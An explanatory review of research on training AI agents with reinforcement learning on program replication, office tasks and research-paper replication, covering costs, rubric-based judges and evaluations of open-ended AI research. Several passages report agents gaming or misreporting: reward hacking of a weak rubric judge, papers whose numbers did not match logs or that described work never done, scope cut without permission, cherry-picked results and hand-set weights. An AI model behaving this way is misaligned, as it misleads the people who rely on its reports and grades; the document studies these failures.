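Mehta and colleagues think the training tasks taught the model to build its own checks. With a hidden grader and no reference program, the model was more likely to earn a high reward when it produced good evidence about its own work. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Their examples all come from tasks the model solved only after training, so the examples can't show how often it builds such checks or how much less often the untrained model did. Surge also did not train a second copy of the model with reference programs available.

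It is therefore unknown whether replication training would discourage the habit. An agent that could run the real zstd would not need to write its own compressor. Doing so would take time and earn no extra reward, so RL would be unlikely to favor it. A model that had practiced only on such tasks might be poor at checking its work without a reference to compare it with.

But the two kinds of practice overlap. When the trained model compared its console with its own emulator, it did what a careful agent does in ProgramBench. Replication tasks give a model plenty of practice at such comparisons, but they don't teach it to work out what could serve as a reference and then build it.

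The only evidence from replication tasks is indirect. MindForge's student could always run the original program in its training examples, yet it also improved on bug-fixing benchmarks that don't provide one. Practice with an original therefore doesn't seem to do serious harm on other tasks, but Chen and colleagues did not study how the student checked its work on those benchmarks.

A direct test would be fairly simple because Egashira and colleagues have already written specifications for 165 of the ProgramBench programs. A lab could train two copies of a model on the same programs, giving one copy the original program to run and the other only the specification. It could then count how often each copy builds its own checks on new tasks.

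A lab could also avoid the problem by using the reference program to produce the tests and then withholding it from the agent. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a related pipeline, in which agents find a feature in a repository, turn its observable behavior into a specification and build an environment around it. Tasks would still be fairly easy to produce, as Mechanize wanted, and the agent would have to find its own evidence that its work is correct. However, a person or model would have to write a complete specification.

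### Better coding from office work

Agents may not need to practice writing software to get better at it. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks. The tasks involved spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web research and some command-line work, but no software engineering. The model's score rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-bench Pro and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.

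In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, a companion paper on the same model, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared the model's attempts at the 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks before and after training. The share of attempts in which it ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. It also reread less material, and its changes added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416.

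Surge AI suggests that long tasks in any field require the same few habits, such as keeping the original goal in mind and checking that each step worked. One office task was to reconcile a library's history books across several files. The untrained model extracted 44 books from part of a spreadsheet and checked only its own extract. The trained model compared two views of the full spreadsheet and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors.

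Other explanations remain possible. Before RL, the model imitated 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, and may have picked up Kimi's general working habits. The reward also favored effort directly, since a low-scoring attempt could earn up to 0.40 for using several tools and finishing normally, even if it met none of the task's criteria. The model's starting score on SWE-bench Pro was also low compared with the 45.4% at which the much smaller but newer Qwen3.6-27B began in MindForge, so some of the gain may come from fixing basic problems that better models no longer have.

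Ritchie and colleagues made only one training run and did not compare office tasks with the same amount of coding practice, so office work may be an inefficient way to improve coding. But SWE-bench Pro scores rose by about five or six points after each of three very different kinds of training: office work, Surge's coding tasks and MindForge's rebuilt programs. The models and methods differed too much for a close comparison, but the similar gains are not evidence that copying programs has special value for this kind of work. They fit the idea that any long task with a reliable grader would help.

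### A few expert tasks or thousands of generated ones

Mehta and colleagues do not say what their 1,700 tasks cost to write. The tasks would have cost $340,000 to $3.4 million at the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's interviewees usually reported. The tokens for ProgramGym's 1,648 environments cost $14,000 to $137,000 under the price assumptions in the previous section.

Tasks much smaller than rebuilding a program can be far cheaper to create. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) describes 1,118 generated environments for practicing with app interfaces, which cost $302 in total, or 27 cents each. About 17% of them failed the pipeline's own check, but the team kept them. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), each of four methods produced 100 verified command-line environments from existing tasks using less than three million tokens in total, or about three cents per environment at $1 per million tokens.

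Expert tasks look expensive next to the compute that Surge used. Each attempt could fill a context window of 262,144 tokens. At the $15 per million tokens that Mechanize assumed, 13,800 attempts of that length would cost about $54,000, or $31 per task. Even at the lowest market price, the tasks would cost six times as much as the compute. Mechanize's rule is that spending on tasks and compute should roughly match, so a lab would have to use each task in several runs to justify buying it.

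Training the same model on the same tasks again may not help. In the office-work experiment, Mehta and colleagues continued RL for a second and third pass through the 363 tasks. Performance did not improve and eventually got worse, and they suggest that a greater variety of tasks would have been more useful. A lab could still reuse expert tasks to train its next model, as long as the tasks are still difficult for that model.

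In return, expert authors may write better specifications. Surge's tasks state each requirement, including what must not change, in a form that a test can check. Generated tests can require a program to reproduce incidental details of the original implementation, as some in ProgramBench did. But MindForge's gains on SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE were about as large as Surge's, even though agents built its 562 training environments. This comparison can't show which kind of task is better, because MindForge started with a weaker model and trained it to imitate a stronger one.

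No published study appears to have trained the same model on each kind of task at equal cost. For $1 million, a lab could buy 500 to 5,000 expert tasks or generate roughly 12,000 to 120,000 environments like ProgramGym's, if it could find enough suitable programs. A fair comparison would also have to count compute. At $31 per task, attempting 12,000 generated tasks would add about $370,000, and attempting 500 expert tasks would add less than $16,000.

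## Replicating research papers: when no exact answer exists

Surge's agents had no reference program, but hidden tests could still check their work. Much of science has no such tests. If someone repeats a published experiment on a smaller computer, the numbers almost never match exactly, so a grader has to judge whether the new result supports the original conclusion.

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Inherent used RL to train an agent on tasks of this kind. They called the collection of tasks Replica and the agent Faraday.

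### A paper with one figure missing

Replica has 310 tasks from 100 papers. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure removed. The agent has one hour to run the experiment, draw the missing figure and write up what it did, using one seventh of a high-end graphics processor. It can search the internet but must not download the original paper or any code derived from it.

A model finds and removes the figures, and a person checks the result, so tasks are easy to produce. Falck and colleagues estimate that three large machine learning conferences could supply 36,000 tasks a year, more than ProgramGym's whole pool of candidate programs.

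Many of the original experiments took far longer than an hour, so the agent has to work out what it can cut while still testing what the experiment was meant to test. One figure compares how well two versions of an LSTM, an older type of neural network, learn precise timing. An agent could test fewer time intervals than the paper did, but leaving out either network would leave nothing to compare. Agents that rebuild programs don't face this choice, because they are supposed to reproduce everything.

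### Replacing exact comparison with a rubric

A rubric lists criteria and describes what earns credit for each. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics written by people to grade replications of 20 machine learning papers. An original author of each paper helped divide the work into small pass-or-fail requirements, 8,316 in all. Each rubric took several weeks to write.

Experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so PaperBench used a model instead, at about $66 per attempt. At that price, grading a single RL group of 16 attempts would cost more than $1,000. The model's judgments scored 0.83 when compared with human graders' judgments, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.49.

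Replica also automates the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.7 writes one for each task without seeing the missing figure, so that the criteria concern the paper's claim rather than details such as the range of an axis. The criteria cover how closely the new figure resembles the original, whether it supports the claim, whether the agent ran the right experiment, how well the agent used its time, and whether it was honest.

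For the LSTM figure, an agent that trains only one of the networks scores 0 on whether it ran the right experiment. An agent that compares both but leaves out some of the connections that distinguish them scores about 0.5. A complete comparison can score 1 even if it covers fewer intervals than the original.

GPT-5.5 then has ten minutes to apply the rubric. It can see the original figure, read the full record of the attempt and rerun the code. It gives each of the five criteria a score from 0 to 1, and the average is the agent's score.

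A grader like this can give credit to a sound experiment whose numbers differ from the published ones. It can also mark down an agent that got the right picture by typing in the expected values, which a comparison of outputs would miss. But its verdict is an opinion, and the published result is a less dependable standard than a reference program, because some published findings don't replicate even when the agent does everything right. Falck and colleagues mostly avoided that problem by choosing well-known papers.

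### Training the agent that directs the coder

Faraday started as Qwen3.6-27B, the model that Chen and colleagues trained in MindForge. Its instructions forbid it to write code, so it delegates coding to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs the far larger GPT-5.5. Training therefore mainly changes how Faraday plans experiments, checks results and decides when to overrule Codex.

The run had 659 updates, each based on eight attempts at each of ten tasks. That comes to about 53,000 attempts, or 27 passes through the 242 training tasks. In the later stages, the judge scored every attempt three times to reduce noise. It also estimated how much each step had contributed, so that useful steps got more credit. When the team went back to crediting every step equally late in the run, training collapsed after about 50 updates.

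The 68 held-out tasks come from fields such as weather forecasting and chemistry, while the training tasks come from machine learning. Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the held-out tasks and 73% of the training tasks. Its average held-out score was about 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

The lead is modest, but it seems to come from the training. Before RL, the same Qwen model with the same scaffold and coding tool did worse than every other agent tested. Falck and colleagues also had Claude rewrite GPT-5.5's prompt 24 times using the judge's feedback, but GPT-5.5's scores barely improved. MindForge had left open whether a better prompt could match the effect of training, and in this experiment it did not.

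In another task from the LSTM paper, a network has to learn to produce regular pulses. When training failed, Codex tried to set the network's weights by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. GPT-5.5, working without Faraday, steered the network toward the desired behavior and then picked a version that happened to show it.

### How far people agree with the judge

The judge that scored this comparison was also used to train Faraday, but not Claude or GPT-5.5. Part of Faraday's lead may therefore come from having learned what this judge scores highly.

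To check the judge, Falck and colleagues asked researchers to rank six attempts at the same task. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

If there are no ties, two rankings agree on a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs.

| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge and people | 0.19 | 60% |
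| Simpler judge and people | 0.15 | 58% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge, run twice | 0.66 | 83% |

The simpler judge uses the same model with one general prompt for all tasks. The study used ten tasks on which the two judges disagreed strongly, so agreement with people is probably higher on ordinary tasks. When the judges ranked a pair differently, people sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which could be due to chance (p = 0.109).

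The rubric clearly made the judge more consistent, but there is only weak evidence that it made the judge more accurate. Consistency helps RL by reducing noise in the scores, but it doesn't help if the judge keeps making the same mistake, which a model can learn to exploit.

In a second study, people ranked Faraday above both rivals in 29 of 41 comparisons, about twice as often as expected by chance. But the study included only Faraday attempts that the judge had already scored at least 0.2 points above both rivals. The result therefore supports the judge's rankings when it scored Faraday clearly higher, but it doesn't support the judge's average scores.

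In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured what can go wrong when the judge is weak. They trained small models to answer medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking the answers against rubrics. The training scores kept rising while scores from three stronger judges leveled off. Late in the medical run, all three judges rejected about 65% of the criteria the model had newly earned credit for, up from 39% at the start. A typical mistake by GPT-4o-mini was to accept an answer that met only one half of a two-part criterion. With a better training judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

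A stronger judge could not make up for what the rubric left out. Strong judges rated the trained model's answers above the untrained model's when given the rubric, but below them without it. After training, the model's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate and less concise. The tests used single answers to questions, so the numbers may not apply to hour-long experiments.

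Automatically written rubrics add another source of error. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, different models write substantially different rubrics, and using a poor rubric can be worse than using none. Replica hides its rubrics from the agent, but an agent trained with RL can still learn from its scores what earns points.

### Six days on an unanswered question

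In a replication task, someone has already found the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers whose findings were not yet public, and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. They call this a shadow evaluation.

One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect that TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, has become less accurate because the data has changed. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional money for graphics processors and full internet access. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

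The authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The TabPFN agent tried a few warning signals from inside the model. When they failed, it concluded that no internal signal could beat simpler methods. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The other agent picked the main personality traits by hand, trained the model on text full of words typical of those traits, and then measured the traits largely by counting such words. David Africa, who reviewed that paper, considered this potentially circular.

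The agents had time to do better. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

Each agent could also send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never accepted one and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a new approach. A rejected paper may need a different idea, whereas a failing test, like those in MirrorCode, points to something specific to fix.

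The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines without help. The authors also thought the agents' initial hypotheses were sensible and close to their own. Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. It found a better dataset but otherwise failed in much the same ways, and it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

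Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had spent months on their own solutions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly.

### 135 follow-up papers

A larger test with newer models had a similar outcome. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, for unpublished ideas that would extend their own papers. The scientists also set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote one paper on each of the 15 ideas. They could see the conditions and had no time limit. None of the 135 papers met every condition.

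That standard is strict, and it hides large differences between agents. GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the conditions specific to each idea. It met at least 90% of the scientist's criteria for success on four of its 15 papers. Many failures were procedural. While 83 papers missed the scientific targets, 128 lacked required files or records. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its own scores deserve some caution.

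The integrity check failed 114 papers, often because their numbers didn't match the logs or the agent described work it had not done. The shadow evaluations found no significant reward hacking, but Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deliberate misrepresentation. Here, a single mismatch between paper and code could fail a submission. Newer models did much better. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 papers, and Opus 4.8 passed on none.

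Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that in 58 of them, agents had been too easily satisfied with their own checks. Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then checked its work against that same schedule and found 41 of 41 runs complete. Surge's model risked the same kind of error when it tested a decompressor with a compressor it had written.

In 34 of the attempts, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall or carried on with a poor solution. In 21, it reduced the scope of the work without permission. When the same agent worked longer on one paper than on another, the result was no better on average. Mechanize hopes to train persistence, but persistence is of little use to an agent that wrongly believes it has finished.

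### What a reference answer settles in advance

Rebuilding a program or replicating a figure does not require choosing a goal. Neither study of open-ended research fully tested whether agents can choose one well, since scientists supplied the questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own. Two AI reviewers gave the five papers average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they thought the main answer was partly predictable from the study's design. AI reviewers are weak evidence, but their marks suggest that the agents did competent work on unambitious questions.

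The agent also knows from a published figure that there is an effect to find and that other people thought it mattered. If its experiment shows no effect, it has most likely made a mistake and should keep trying. In new research, the effect may not exist, so a researcher has to decide whether to improve the experiment, change the approach or report a failure, and then judge whether anyone would care about the result. The TabPFN agent got these decisions wrong, and replication gives little practice at them.

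Replication gives some practice at weighing unclear requirements. With only an hour, Faraday has to choose between a larger model, more repetitions and more conditions, but which of these matters most depends on the paper's claim. Designing a warning system for TabPFN involves a harder choice, because a more sensitive detector misses fewer failures but sends more false alarms. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on who will use the system, and there is no original to consult.

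### The case that replication teaches research

Falck and colleagues argue that replication is closer to original research than it looks. A paper leaves out many details, so anyone repeating the work has to guess them, test the guesses and revise them. The same skills are useful for designing new experiments, and many human researchers start their careers by replicating papers.

The failures in open-ended research give this argument some support. Agents used tiny hand-picked datasets, skipped planned experiments and settled for easier versions of the task. Replica's rubrics penalize all three. Faraday outperformed its rivals most in the depth of its experiments and in reproducing the paper's claim. Rebuilding programs may help with exploration too, since MindForge's student examined more of each original program after training.

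The only test of Faraday beyond replication used 20 tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 adapted from ten papers. Half kept the paper's claim but changed the data or setting, and half changed the claim, usually to its opposite. Faraday outscored GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20. Falck and colleagues caution that they never checked their judge against human judgments on such tasks.

The reversed claims are especially hard to interpret. "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization," which introduced a standard method for training neural networks, found that leaving out one correction step can make training unstable. The adapted task asks for a figure showing that the step is unnecessary. If the original finding is right, a fair experiment should contradict the requested figure, and a high score might mean only that the agent found settings that hide the problem. The tasks with new data are better evidence, but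 they are closer to ordinary replication. Both kinds of task give the agent a claim to demonstrate.

The studies of open-ended research can't settle the argument either, because they did not compare agents with and without replication training. They show that leading agents lack certain skills, but they don't show that replication fails to teach those skills. Running Faraday and the untrained Qwen model on the 15 ideas from Lee and colleagues would be a direct test, although the context window limits Faraday to about eight hours of work.

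Replica could also come closer to open-ended research by including false claims. An agent that knew some claims were false could no longer assume that a failed experiment was its own fault. It would have to gather enough evidence to tell a bad experiment from a false claim, which the TabPFN agent failed to do. Falck and colleagues treat findings that don't replicate as a difficulty in expanding the collection, because the judge would have to recognize them and the agent would have to report them honestly.
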